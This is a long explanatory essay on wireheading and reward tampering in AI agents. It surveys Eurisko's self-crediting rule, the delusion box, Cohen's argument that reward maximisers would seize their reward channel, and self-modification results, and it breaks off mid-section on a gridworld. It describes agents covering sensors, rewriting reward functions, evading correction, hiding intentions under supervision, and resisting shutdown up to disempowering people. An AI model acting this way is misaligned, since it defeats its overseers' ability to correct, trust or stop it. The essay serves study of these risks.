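# Wireheading and reward tampering in intelligent agents, and the limits of guilt, shame and boredom as safeguards

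## What wireheading and reward tampering are

Wireheading means producing a reward directly instead of doing what the reward is meant to encourage. The idea goes back to the 1950s, when James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains and let the rats stimulate themselves by pressing a lever. The name comes from Larry Niven's 1969 science-fiction novella about people addicted to electric current in the brain's pleasure centre, and AI researchers later applied it to machines that gain control of their own reward.

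Suppose a robot's job is to keep a room clean. It has a sensor that detects dirt and a program that scores each reading zero if it shows no dirt and below zero if it does. The robot chooses its movements to make its total score as high as possible. It can do this by cleaning the floor, but it can also leave the floor dirty and put a cloth over the sensor, because a covered sensor registers no dirt and zero is the highest possible score.

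The robot is an agent, a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal or a score. The number is its reward signal, the quantity in a brain or a program that reinforces behaviour or that a designer builds an agent to maximise. The reward function is the rule that turns a reading into a number. The reward channel is everything between the dirt on the floor and the number in the robot's memory. It includes the sensor, the reward function, any person or program that judges the result, and the memory (in an animal, the nerves) that carries the number. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, depends on this channel working as its designer expects.

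The reward an agent receives is only a proxy for what its designer wants. A designer who wants a clean room can only program in some measurement of cleanliness. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number that reaches the agent. When a cleaning robot's sensor is covered, the observed reward is at its maximum while the intended reward is low.

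Animals are in a similar position. Natural selection favours traits that increase fitness, meaning the number of descendants an animal leaves, but no animal can sense its own fitness. It senses sweetness, warmth and sexual pleasure, which tended to accompany survival and reproduction in its ancestors' surroundings. Contraception allows people to have sexual pleasure without conceiving. Unlike a designer, evolution has no intentions, so calling pleasure a reward "for" reproduction is shorthand for saying that selection preserved pleasure because it led to reproduction.

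### Reward hacking, reward tampering and wireheading

Reward hacking, the broadest of the three terms, means getting high reward in a way the designer did not intend, with or without tampering with the reward channel. A standard example is a program that learned to play a boat-racing game and circled one spot, collecting the same stray reward repeatedly and never heading for the finish line. The reward channel worked correctly, and the program earned its points under the rules of the game, but its designers had made a mistake in choosing those points as the thing to maximise.

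Reward tampering is interference with the reward channel's inputs, its function, or the feedback that trains it. Everitt and colleagues exclude the boat from this category because it gamed its reward function without altering it. A rough test for telling gaming from tampering is whether a better reward function would have cured the problem. It would have for the boat, but it would help much less with the robot. If the designer added a penalty for blank readings, the robot could replace the cloth with a photograph of a clean floor held in front of the sensor.

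Wireheading is when an agent produces its reward signal directly instead of bringing about what the signal was meant to indicate. Authors disagree a good deal about what the word means.

Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" for one kind of tampering, in which the agent alters the program that computes the reward, or that program's output. They have separate names for interfering with human feedback and for interfering with the information the reward function receives. By their definition, the robot with the cloth tampers but does not wirehead. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, count corrupted observations and corrupted beliefs as wireheading too. They also propose a behavioural test, in which an agent is vulnerable to wireheading if it chooses to act differently from a counterpart that has no access to its own internal parts.

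Majha and colleagues conjecture that every conflict between an agent's goals and its designer's is either wireheading or specification gaming, their term for exploiting flaws in the design of the reward function. That looks too strong, because training can also produce a program that pursues a goal different from the reward that shaped it. Everitt and colleagues set this possibility aside as a separate problem.

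The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses the word most broadly. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, he includes caffeine, painkillers, birth control and paid-for product reviews, and he classes sensory illusions such as television, novels and video games as "indirect" wireheading. Used this broadly, the word covers nearly every pleasure that does not lead to food or children, and it no longer distinguishes the cases that matter. A workable definition between the narrow and broad usages is that an agent wireheads when it produces the reward signal directly, at any point along the channel.

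Tampering then covers some conduct that is not wireheading, most clearly preventing a correction. Suppose a robot has a faulty reward function and avoids the technician who is coming to repair it. The robot has overwritten nothing, and its reward signal is the same as before. Everitt and colleagues would still call this tampering. Under their definition, a designer expects the reward function to match the intended one, at least eventually, provided that certain conditions hold, such as the agent leaving the code alone and not avoiding the people who update it. The agent tampers when it influences the function by making one of those conditions fail.

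An observer therefore cannot identify tampering from the agent's movements alone. Changing a number in a computer's memory is the same kind of physical event whether the number records a room's temperature or the agent's reward. The observer also has to know which part of the world serves as the reward function and what the designer assumed about it.

### Where an agent can interfere

An agent can interfere with the channel at several points, starting outside the machine. In *The Wirehead Problem*, Tyler imagines a very capable AI system whose task is to cool the planet. Its builders give it thermometers and tell it to bring the readings down. It puts the thermometers into liquid nitrogen. They still work correctly, but they now measure the temperature of the nitrogen. The system has changed only the small part of the world that its sensors sample. Tyler argues that a designer who wants the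 planet cooled, rather than the readings lowered, has to give the machine an understanding of what temperature is and how instruments measure it, which is much harder than wiring up a thermometer.

The cloth works one step further in, at the sensor. Majha and colleagues distinguish two ways to tamper here. An agent can replace the readings, so that what reaches the reward function no longer depends on the sensor, or it can alter how the sensor responds, so that every possible state of the room produces the reading for a clean floor. Either change increases the reward only because the reward function works from readings. If it worked from the room itself, covering the sensor would gain the robot no reward. Majha and colleagues point out that in the real world a reward always depends on some observation, which an agent may be able to corrupt. Textbook models often assume instead that the reward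 depends directly on the true state of the world.

An agent can also tamper with its reward function. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer. It works out how to write its own update and installs a reward function that always returns the maximum. Its sensors and surroundings are unchanged, so it could see a dirty floor accurately and still receive full reward.

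An agent may also leave the function alone and change the function's stored output. Tyler's example is a program built to find as many prime numbers as possible, with a counter that records how many it has found. Raising the counter directly takes far less work than testing numbers. Everitt and colleagues describe a case they call "partially real". Some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves in the game, but an agent that discovers the bug and uses it to set its own score to the maximum is so far hypothetical.

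In many systems the judgement comes from people, or from a second model trained to predict what people would approve, so the judge is part of the channel. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that the algorithms which select social media posts influence users' emotional state so that they give more "likes". They leave open whether this is true and whether the algorithms' task is to serve useful content, but if both hold, this kind of tampering is already happening. When the judge is a model, hacking and tampering are harder to distinguish. An agent hacks the model if it writes flattering text that the model overrates, and tampers if it alters the ratings from which the model learns. Yampolskiy lists a more speculative possibility, in which machines alter people to be perfectly happy with the world as it is and collect the reward for human happiness without further effort.

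The last place an agent can tamper with is its own beliefs, which become a target under a proposed fix for sensor tampering. Bill Hibbard, a researcher on AI safety, suggested in 2012 that the reward function should work from the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. A robot that covers its sensor with a cloth would then gain nothing, because it would still believe that the floor is dirty. But that belief is stored in memory, where the agent may be able to change it. Majha and colleagues describe a cleaning agent that finds the memory entry for the state of the room and writes in whichever belief earns the most reward. Alternatively, it replaces the routine that updates its beliefs with one that treats every observation as evidence of a clean room. Majha and colleagues say it is unclear whether revising beliefs strictly by the laws of probability would prevent this,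 and most real systems can only approximate such revision anyway.

### Eurisko

Yampolskiy surveyed the subject in 2014 and found two historical cases of wireheading by a machine, both from Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat described in *EURISKO* (1983). Lenat built it at Stanford University to discover new concepts and new heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding further concepts. Eurisko could inspect and change its own rules. It gave each rule a number called Worth and recorded which rules had helped to produce each new idea, so that a rule connected with many good discoveries rose in value.

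One of the first rules that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, by the journalist George Johnson (1984), gives the top of the scale as 1,000. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but at first could not see what made the rule so good. Watching it closely, they found that it waited for valuable conjectures to appear, added its own name to the list of their discoverers, and did nothing else of any use.

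In the terms set out above, Worth was the reward signal, and the list of discoverers, which H59 falsified, was part of the reward channel. Eurisko generated rules by varying older ones. One variant happened to write its own name on the list, and the scoring system promoted it, with no planning or foresight involved. A process that produces variants and keeps the high scorers can therefore tamper with its reward without understanding it, as long as the variants can alter the record used for scoring.

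The repair was awkward because Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He settled on a small body of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. Yampolskiy expects this kind of separation to work for systems of limited ability, but to fail against one that can break the protection or get a third party to break it.

The other case is Lenat's recollection of Eurisko, which Yampolskiy quotes. Lenat would leave Eurisko running overnight and often found it inactive in the morning. It had changed its rules of judgement so that "making no errors at all" counted for as much as "making productive new discoveries", and it then avoided errors by doing nothing for the rest of the night. Eurisko had changed its reward function, whereas H59 had interfered with the record of credit. Lenat's account is slightly uncertain evidence that Eurisko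 changed its standard in order to be idle, because in his telling it changed the standard first and then found that idleness satisfied it.

Not every fault in a program that rewrites itself is of this type. Lenat also reports a rule that all machine-made rules were terrible and should be deleted. Eurisko chose that rule as one of the first to delete. The rule was bad, but it had not gained any unearned reward.

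### Counterfeit money and exam cheating

Human institutions also use proxies, and people interfere with them. Yampolskiy compares money to a reward signal. It is supposed to measure the value of goods and services, but a counterfeiter obtains it without supplying either. Examination marks are supposed to measure what a student has learned, but some students copy from better ones, some bribe their teachers, and some break into the school's computer to change the grade. The distinctions made for machines apply fairly well here. Copying exploits a weakness in the test without changing how it is marked, whereas changing the grade in the computer tampers with a stored value. Yampolskiy also cites the finding that teachers joined in the cheating once their pay depended on their pupils' results, in which case the people judging the work corrupt the reward signal themselves.

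These cases resemble wireheading in that a measure is separated from the thing it measures, but they don't involve tampering with the agent's own reward signal. A forger wants banknotes, which are society's measure, for what they will buy, such as a house or a car. Forging them doesn't change his wants, and he still has to go out into the world to satisfy them, whereas a rat that stimulates its own brain already has the reward. Forgery also requires other people to accept the forged notes, and they have every reason to check. Tyler attributes the relative rarity of such behaviour to countermeasures, chiefly police surveillance.

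Counterfeiting is therefore good evidence that people will pursue a measure directly when that is easier than achieving what it is meant to measure, but weak evidence about what an agent would do with control over its own reward. An agent with that control may still interact with the world. Heroin users act directly on the brain's reward system, as Tyler observes, but they still need money for the next dose, which can lead to crime and violence.

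## Why an agent that maximises its reward signal would tamper with it

A reward maximiser is an agent that chooses actions by the reward signal it expects to receive, whatever produces that signal. The standard objective in reinforcement learning describes such an agent. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and the objective is to choose the policy with the highest expected sum of received rewards:

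maximise over policies π: E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ]

Here r₁ is the reward that reaches the agent at the first step, T is the horizon (the number of steps that count), and E is an average over everything the agent is unsure about. The formula includes only the rewards the agent receives, so a clean floor and a cloth over the sensor matter to the cleaning robot only insofar as they change those rewards.

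Textbook theory leaves out this problem because it places the source of the reward outside the agent's environment, where the agent's actions can't affect it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the computer storing a real system's reward is part of that system's environment. The agent can therefore change the stored number, and it can compare doing so with honest work by the total reward it expects from each.

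### A ten-step example

Suppose an agent has 10 steps. If it does its task honestly, it receives a reward of 1 per step, for a total of 10. If it instead spends the first 2 steps breaking into the memory that holds its reward, it receives nothing for those steps but can then give itself 10 at each of the remaining 8, for a total of 80. An agent that maximises total reward would therefore tamper, even with no desire to cheat.

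For a horizon of T steps, honest work earns T and tampering earns 10(T − 2).

| Horizon T | Honest work | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 80 |
| 100 | 100 | 980 |

Honest work and tampering earn the same total reward when the agent looks T = 20/9, or about 2.2, steps ahead, so an agent that looks 2 steps ahead works honestly and one that looks 3 steps ahead tampers. More generally, if honest work earns h per step and tampering earns b per step after a break-in that takes c steps, tampering earns more in total when T is greater than cb/(b − h). If the break-in took 9 steps instead of 2, an agent that looks ten steps ahead would earn 10 either way, and one that looks further ahead would earn more by tampering. If honest work also earned 10 per step, tampering would never earn more, however far ahead the agent looked.

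Even a very impatient agent can still gain more by tampering. Suppose the run never ends and the agent values reward at each step half as much as reward at the step before. Honest work is then worth 2 and tampering 5. Honest work is worth more only if the agent discounts reward by more than about two-thirds per step.

The risk of getting caught is a stronger safeguard, but it has to be high. The ten-step agent still does better by tampering unless the chance that an operator notices the break-in and stops it before it collects any reward is above 87.5%.

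All this describes the best policy for the objective. A particular training process may or may not produce an agent that follows it.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), the computer scientists Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked which kinds of goal lead an agent to deceive itself. They started from AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the best expected future. No computer could run it, but it shows what an ideal chooser would do with a given goal.

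Ring and Orseau then add a delusion box, a device between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box. The world returns an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the output. At first the box passes observations through unchanged. The agent does not know about the box in advance, but they assume that it has explored enough to think the box probably exists.

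They give the box to four agents, which differ in what they maximise and in how they weigh the future.

The reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward, a number between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of each observation. It programs the box to replace that number with 1. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest behaviour in a world with a box. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P. Leaving it alone gives at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes that the agent would get the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box if P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), and may use it at lower values. This threshold is about 67% if r̄ is 0.5, and about 91% if r̄ is 0.9.

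The goal-seeking agent scores 1 when it reaches its goal, which it can do only once, and sooner is better. It also uses the box, because it judges success only by its observations. It finds the shortest series of observations that would count as success and has the box produce it. If the real task takes 10 steps and a convincing series of observations takes 3, then by Ring and Orseau's formula, the agent uses the box if it puts the probability that the box exists above 1 in 128.

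The prediction-seeking agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts its next observation. The real world is complicated and causes prediction errors, so the agent makes the box output something perfectly predictable.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves as its designer would expect. It maximises what it learns about its environment by ruling out as many possible environments as it can. Once it knows that there is a box, it can learn nothing more from the box's output, because the agent wrote the box's program. Using the box would also hide the world the agent still has to learn about, so the ideal version of this agent does not consistently use the box.

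Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence, which is a large step from their result. An agent that only wants information has no reason to cool a planet or clean a room, and it could harm people in the course of an experiment. The result also depends on how the agent measures knowledge. The environments they consider are programs that always return the same observation for a given history of actions, so they contain no noise. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a master's thesis at the Australian National University, ran three knowledge-seeking agents in a small simulated world with a source of random noise. Two of them seek observations they cannot predict. They stayed with the noise and stopped exploring, evidently because it gave them high scores while teaching them nothing. The third, which scores how much its beliefs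 change, explored normally.

The other three agents' scores depend only on what they observe, so an agent that controls its observations also controls its score. A series of false observations can satisfy even the goal-seeking agent's goal, although that goal sounds as though it concerns the world. Ring and Orseau present their reasoning as arguments rather than full proofs, but it is hard to fault for these three agents.

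### A demonstration in a browser

Aslanides also built a demonstration of wireheading in AIXIjs, his software for running simplified versions of AIXI and related agents in a web browser. The agent moves around a grid, looking for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile lets it alter its own sensors so that every later observation carries a reward of about 10 to the power of 16, the largest whole number the programming language can safely handle.

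The agent plans 6 steps ahead. It explores normally until the self-modification tile comes within that range, then stops exploring and heads straight for the tile. After that, every action gives the maximum reward, so the agent no longer has any incentive to do anything useful.

This illustrates the arithmetic of the ten-step example, including the role of the horizon, since the tile does not affect the agent's plans while it is more than 6 steps away. It is poor evidence about whether a machine would discover tampering unaided, because Aslanides put the opportunity on the map and let the agent take it with a single ordinary move.

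### The message and what it refers to

A reward is supposed to represent something else, such as the state of a floor or a person's satisfaction. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent learning its goal from observations can never separate the reward from what it represents.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter explain the argument with a thought experiment in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box and sends the number to the agent as its reward. Because the measure is perfect, the usual worry that the designer has chosen the wrong one doesn't apply.

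Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen so far. In what Cohen calls the distal model, reward equals the number on the box; in the proximal model, it equals the number the camera records. The two models make the same predictions as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, which refutes the distal model. From then on the agent tries to maximise the number the camera records, regardless of the state of the world.

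Every reward the agent has ever had came through the signal, so observations cannot refute the hypothesis that reward tracks the signal, though they can refute the hypothesis that reward tracks how good the world is.

In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a host suggests that designers could teach the agent the difference by holding up the paper themselves during training and telling it that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that they would need some way to tell it, such as a button that cancels a reward. The proximal model then becomes "reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button", which fits the new evidence as well as the distal model does. This version is a little more complicated, and Cohen thinks researchers could look into whether enough such complications would stop an agent from considering the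 proximal model at all.

The argument rests on six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the information is worth the cost.
3. It does not start with a strong bias towards the distal model.
4. Testing the two models costs it little.
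5. Its range of possible actions is rich enough to include some way of taking lasting control of its reward.
6. It would beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead to an agent that tries to tamper, and the last two to one that succeeds against human opposition. Cohen estimated how likely the assumptions are to fail in an essay for a prize competition, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. His estimates apply to very advanced agents whose developers don't try to avoid the assumptions. He gives a 40% chance that assumption 2 fails for at least 40% of such agents, a 30% chance that assumption 4 fails for at least 30%, and a 25% chance that assumption 3 fails for at least 35%. He deliberately made these figures optimistic. They are one person's judgement, but they indicate where he expects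 exceptions.

He describes an exception to each of these assumptions in the interview. He has designed an agent that breaks assumption 2, though he doubts that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning would produce one by accident. Assumption 4 fails for an agent that cares only about its next five rewards, because a test would use up much of the time that matters to it. Assumption 3 probably fails for a chess program. "I get reward for winning at chess" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving a planet, a computer and a simulated chessboard, so the program would have no reason to test the more complex one. An agent that works in the real world already has to understand cameras and computers, so the proximal model adds little complexity for it.

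The weakest point is probably assumption 1, which Cohen considers fairly safe. He takes it to imply that the agent is trying to maximise reward, but some critics deny this. The interviewer raises the view in Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. On this view, reward works like a breeder who picks the best dog from each litter. The dogs get better at the task over the generations, but no dog needs to want anything that corresponds to the breeder's choice. Similarly, training by reward selects an agent's behaviour without determining what the agent will pursue.

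Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. It can do well only if it uses the score to work out what to do and then tries to raise the score. He also finds it implausible that an agent could collect reward far better than any person in all kinds of settings without trying to.

This shows that a capable agent has to treat reward as evidence about its task, but not that it would be satisfied with a forged reward. Someone who learns a new game from its score does not usually think that typing in a high score counts as winning. As long as forgery is impossible, a reward maximiser plays the same way as that person. Anyone watching the agent therefore has the same problem that the agent has with the camera, because a record of honest success fits both an agent that wants the reward and one that wants to do the task. Both sides should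 be less confident as a result.

Cohen argues in his essay that people are not a counterexample, because they have innate drives that learning by reward did not create, such as sexual attraction that begins before any sexual experience. He therefore treats their lack of interest in maximising reward as weak evidence about a machine that learns only from reward. This is a fair reply, but it narrows his conclusion, because some systems learn from more than reward. In the interview, he describes ChatGPT as trying both to continue text plausibly and to earn reward.

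Bengio and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a slightly different argument. An agent may never have tampered during training, because people were watching. Once it understands how its own computer works, it may notice that every past success ended with a high value in one memory location. A smart agent motivated by reward could then reasonably conclude that it only needs to put a high value there. They compare it to a bear cub that does tricks for fish and then grows into a grizzly that can take the fish from the trainer's hands.

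The comparison correctly shows that training by reward stops working when the trainee can seize the reward. But the bear's theft is closer to bank robbery than to wireheading, because the bear takes food it wants and leaves its own reward signal alone. Bengio and colleagues also don't provide independent support for the 2022 argument, because Cohen is one of them, they cite the 2022 paper for the claim that tampering is optimal, and they too start from an agent motivated by reward.

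### Dangerous or inert

A successful wirehead might seem harmless. In the AIXIjs demonstration, the agent had no further use for the world, and Lenat's Eurisko sat idle overnight once idleness met its standard. Cohen's interviewer argues that changing a line of its own code must be much easier for an agent than taking over the world, so the agent should do that first and would then have achieved its goal.

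Cohen replies that if the operators find that the agent has changed the code to set its reward to the maximum, they will probably switch it off, and the reward will stop. An agent that counts long-term reward would therefore plan both to change the code and to make sure that nobody can reverse the change.

Cohen and Hutter name asteroids, cosmic rays and interfering humans as threats to the camera. More energy can always reduce the risk a little further, so the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. Bengio and colleagues add that the agent needs electricity and spare parts, which could lead it to control much of the economy that supplies them. It would also have to prevent anyone from shutting it down, and they think this might lead it to disempower or eliminate people. Tyler uses his heroin users to make the general point that pleasure takes effort to maintain.

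A second part of Ring and Orseau's paper supports this more formally. They let the environment rewrite the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. In a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent either stays as it is or becomes a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zero. The box gives the intact agent a reward of 1 at every step and gives the simpleton nothing. The agent therefore receives maximum reward exactly when its code is intact, so the ideal reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent built only to survive.

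The reward-maximising agent falsifies only its reward and still receives the rest of each observation, so it can watch for threats. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their view of the world to get their scores, which leaves them blind. Ring and Orseau expect that a goal-seeking agent might first look for somewhere safe to use the box, whether by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because each look at the world risks a wrong prediction. An agent that has to blind itself to wirehead is easier to switch off, though it may be dangerous while it prepares.

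Whether a wirehead stays passive depends mainly on its horizon, on whether its reward has a limit, and on the risk of interruption.

In the ten-step example, the short horizon gives the agent little reason to protect itself. After the break-in it has 8 rewarded steps left. If there is a 1% chance before each one that someone switches it off for good, it can expect about 76 points. Reducing the risk to 0.1% would raise this to nearly 80. The gain of about 3 points is less than a single step of tampered reward, so the agent would not delay even one step to make itself safer. If the run had no last step, the same reduction would raise the expected total from 990 to 9,990, and long preparations would be worthwhile. Heavy discounting has much the same effect as a short horizon. An agent that halves the value of each successive step values a reward 20 steps away at less than a millionth of its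 full value, so it has almost no reason to defend itself against distant threats.

An agent with a limit on reward per step still has a reason to act, because it can try to make the maximum last longer. Cohen's example is an agent that could raise its chance of full reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. It would do so, because nothing in its objective penalises effort. If total reward is limited instead, an agent can reach a point where it has nothing left to gain or protect, as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent does after the one success available to it. With no limit at all, an agent might never stop seeking more reward, even in perfect safety, because it could always use more memory to store a larger number.

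If there is no risk of interruption, as in the AIXIjs grid, every action is equally good to the agent once the reward is at its maximum, so it may keep still or it may act. But if there is any risk, and guarding the reward reduces that risk, then guarding is better than doing nothing.

The same risk can deter an agent too weak to remove it. Cohen says that an agent unable to take over would be shut down for anything that looked bad, so tampering would be a poor way for it to earn long-term reward. In the ten-step example, a chance of detection above 87.5% keeps the agent from tampering. Bengio and colleagues infer from this that a capable agent would hide its intentions and behave well until it had a workable plan, so good behaviour under supervision would be weak evidence that it was safe.

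The dangerous outcome therefore requires much more than tampering does. The agent needs a long horizon and enough ability to defeat people trying to stop it. Cohen's interviewer objects that large and capable groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and Cohen agrees that it is hard. His essay does not claim that a human-level AI could do it. He also doubts that other AI systems would work as guards, because if they maximise reward too, a more advanced agent could offer them full reward forever for not interfering, and they would have no reason to refuse. He may be right about such guards, but guards that cared about something other than reward might refuse.

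### What the argument presupposes

To tamper with its reward channel, an agent must think it likely enough that the channel exists and can be changed. Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser does not use the delusion box, which would let it alter its own inputs, while it thinks the box is unlikely to exist.

The agent also needs a way to reach the channel. A chess program that can only move pieces may have no sequence of moves that changes how the computer scores the game. A designer can remove the agent's access, but each new ability, such as writing code or sending messages, may restore it.

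Planning matters because an agent often has to give up some reward before tampering brings any. In the ten-step example, the first two steps earn nothing, and an agent that repeated whatever had just earned reward would never get through them. Some kinds of tampering need no planning. Eurisko's rule H59, for example, falsified the record of credit without any foresight. But an agent that tampers at its first opportunity has to predict the result.

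Finally, the agent has to care about the signal itself. This is the hardest condition to check from outside, and the argument does not show that every intelligent agent would meet it. An agent that judged the two plans by its existing goals, such as getting the work done, would have no reason to tamper for the 80 points, because tampering leaves the work undone for all 10 steps.

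## Why an agent that judges by its present goals would refuse, and where the refusal fails

In the ten-step example, the agent prefers honest work if it counts work done instead of reward received. The 80 points of tampered reward no longer count, so honest work scores 10 and tampering scores 0. A mixed plan, in which the agent spends two steps breaking into its memory and then goes back to work, scores 8.

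A present-goal agent ranks possible futures, including those in which it has changed itself, by the goals it has now. The changed agent might rate its own situation as perfect, but the present agent gives that rating no weight when it decides. Researchers usually write such goals as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible future a number for how good it is.

### The chess machine

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. One is to try to preserve their goals, because a system is more likely to achieve its current goals if its future versions share them.

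In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Omohundro imagines a machine whose utility is the number of chess games it will ever win. The machine keeps a count of its wins in memory, and raising that count without playing would be the equivalent of wireheading. The machine uses its model of the world to predict that a version of itself with this habit would spend its time on the counter and win fewer games. The plan therefore scores badly, and the machine works to prevent it. The argument assumes that the machine's model represents "games of chess" and "winning" correctly.

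Daniel Dewey extended the argument to memories and sensors in *Learning What to Value* (2011), which Yampolskiy also quotes. Dewey's agent scores its whole history of actions and observations. It would not rewrite its utility function or falsify its memories, because neither is likely to lead to a history that its present function rates highly. Sensor tampering is harder to rule out, because it does produce favourable observations. Dewey replies that the history also contains evidence of the tampering, so a properly designed utility function would treat the later observations as unreliable, though the designer has to build this in.

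Hibbard's proposal, in which the agent scores its model of the world instead of its observations, automatically provides some of the suspicion. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011, published in a journal in 2012) gives two worked examples. In one, the agent observes a switch that changes to a random position every four steps. The agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts the next position, and it can overwrite its observations. If it doesn't overwrite them, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it keeps overwriting them, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it chooses not to.

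In the other example, the agent has to match a quantity that it can't see directly and must infer from two visible ones. Each step has a 1% chance of disruption, which makes old observations less useful, so this agent also keeps looking. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, the agent could learn the pattern once and gain nothing from further observation. This agent avoids self-deception because it needs information, so when it needs none, it has no reason to prefer true observations to false ones. Hibbard also acknowledges that two examples do not prove that a broad class of agents would behave this way.

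### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when an agent would leave its goals unchanged. In their model, the agent can rewrite its utility function, or its whole rule for choosing actions, at any step without penalty. One of their examples is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug also lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives every situation the top score of 1.

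Whether the agent types the command depends on which utility function it uses to score future events, and on whether it foresees that its changed self will make different decisions. Let u₁ be its present utility function, let u₂, u₃ and so on be its utility functions at later steps, and let h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on be the history up to the end of each step. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less.

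- The hedonistic agent maximises E[ u₂(h₁) + γ·u₃(h₂) + γ²·u₄(h₃) + … ]. It scores each future step by the function it will have by then.
- The ignorant agent maximises E[ u₁(h₁) + γ·u₁(h₂) + γ²·u₁(h₃) + … ]. It uses its present function, but E averages over futures in which its present decision rule stays in charge whatever it does to itself.
- The realistic agent maximises the same sum as the ignorant agent, but E averages over futures in which each changed version of the agent makes its own decisions.

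Suppose the agent will play ten games and would win half of them if it tried. If it types the command, every outcome will satisfy it, so it will play carelessly and lose all ten. If we ignore the discount, the three agents value the two plans as follows.

| Agent | Leaves its goal alone | Types the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0 |

Everitt and colleagues proved a general result for each agent. For the hedonistic agent, installing the function that returns 1 is always optimal, because it gives a total of 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. This holds even if the agent correctly forecasts how its behaviour will change, so better foresight would not give it a reason to refuse.

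The ignorant agent assigns the same value to any two plans that differ only in how the agent rewrites itself. It therefore has no reason to change its goals or to avoid changing them, and may damage itself by accident.

The realistic agent changes itself only in ways that are harmless by its original standard, u₁. To prove this, suppose the agent could install a successor that would act worse, as judged by u₁, after some possible observation. The agent foresees this, so installing that successor has a lower expected score than keeping the present decision rule, and an optimal agent won't do it. Any successor it does install is therefore also optimal by u₁, and the same reasoning applies at the next step. The agent can still make useful changes, such as ones that let it compute faster.

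Hibbard had already proved a similar result, but for an agent that changes itself only if the change is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues showed that the realistic agent is safe however it chooses between options it rates equally, which matters because a designer can't rely on it to choose the safe one.

Goal preservation is a problem when the original goal is wrong. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct its utility function. If its utility function is meant to change as it learns what people want, it will try to stop the learning. It may also stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers its expected score.

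### Rocks and diamonds

In their later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues examine the problem of correction in a gridworld, a board of squares on which a simulated agent moves. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it receives

reward = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area).

The designer wants diamonds, so the intended weights are d = +1 for diamonds and r = −1 for rocks. The game starts with a faulty reward function that favours rocks. One square holds a user, who sets both weights to their intended values if the agent passes. Two other squares hold the weights, and stepping on one switches that weight between +1 and −1. The designer assumes that the agent won't walk around the user or step on the weights. Doing either counts as tampering.

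Suppose the board has one diamond and two rocks. With the intended weights, the agent can earn at most 1 per step. With the faulty weights, it can earn 2 by collecting the rocks, and with both weights at +1 it can earn 3 by collecting everything. An ordinary reward maximiser therefore sets both weights to +1.

Everitt and colleagues analyse this with a causal influence diagram, a drawing of what can affect what in a decision problem. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles everything else. Solid arrows show causal influence. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a reward. On the gridworld's diagram, two routes lead from the first action to the next reward:

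- action → positions of rocks and diamonds → reward
- action → weights → reward

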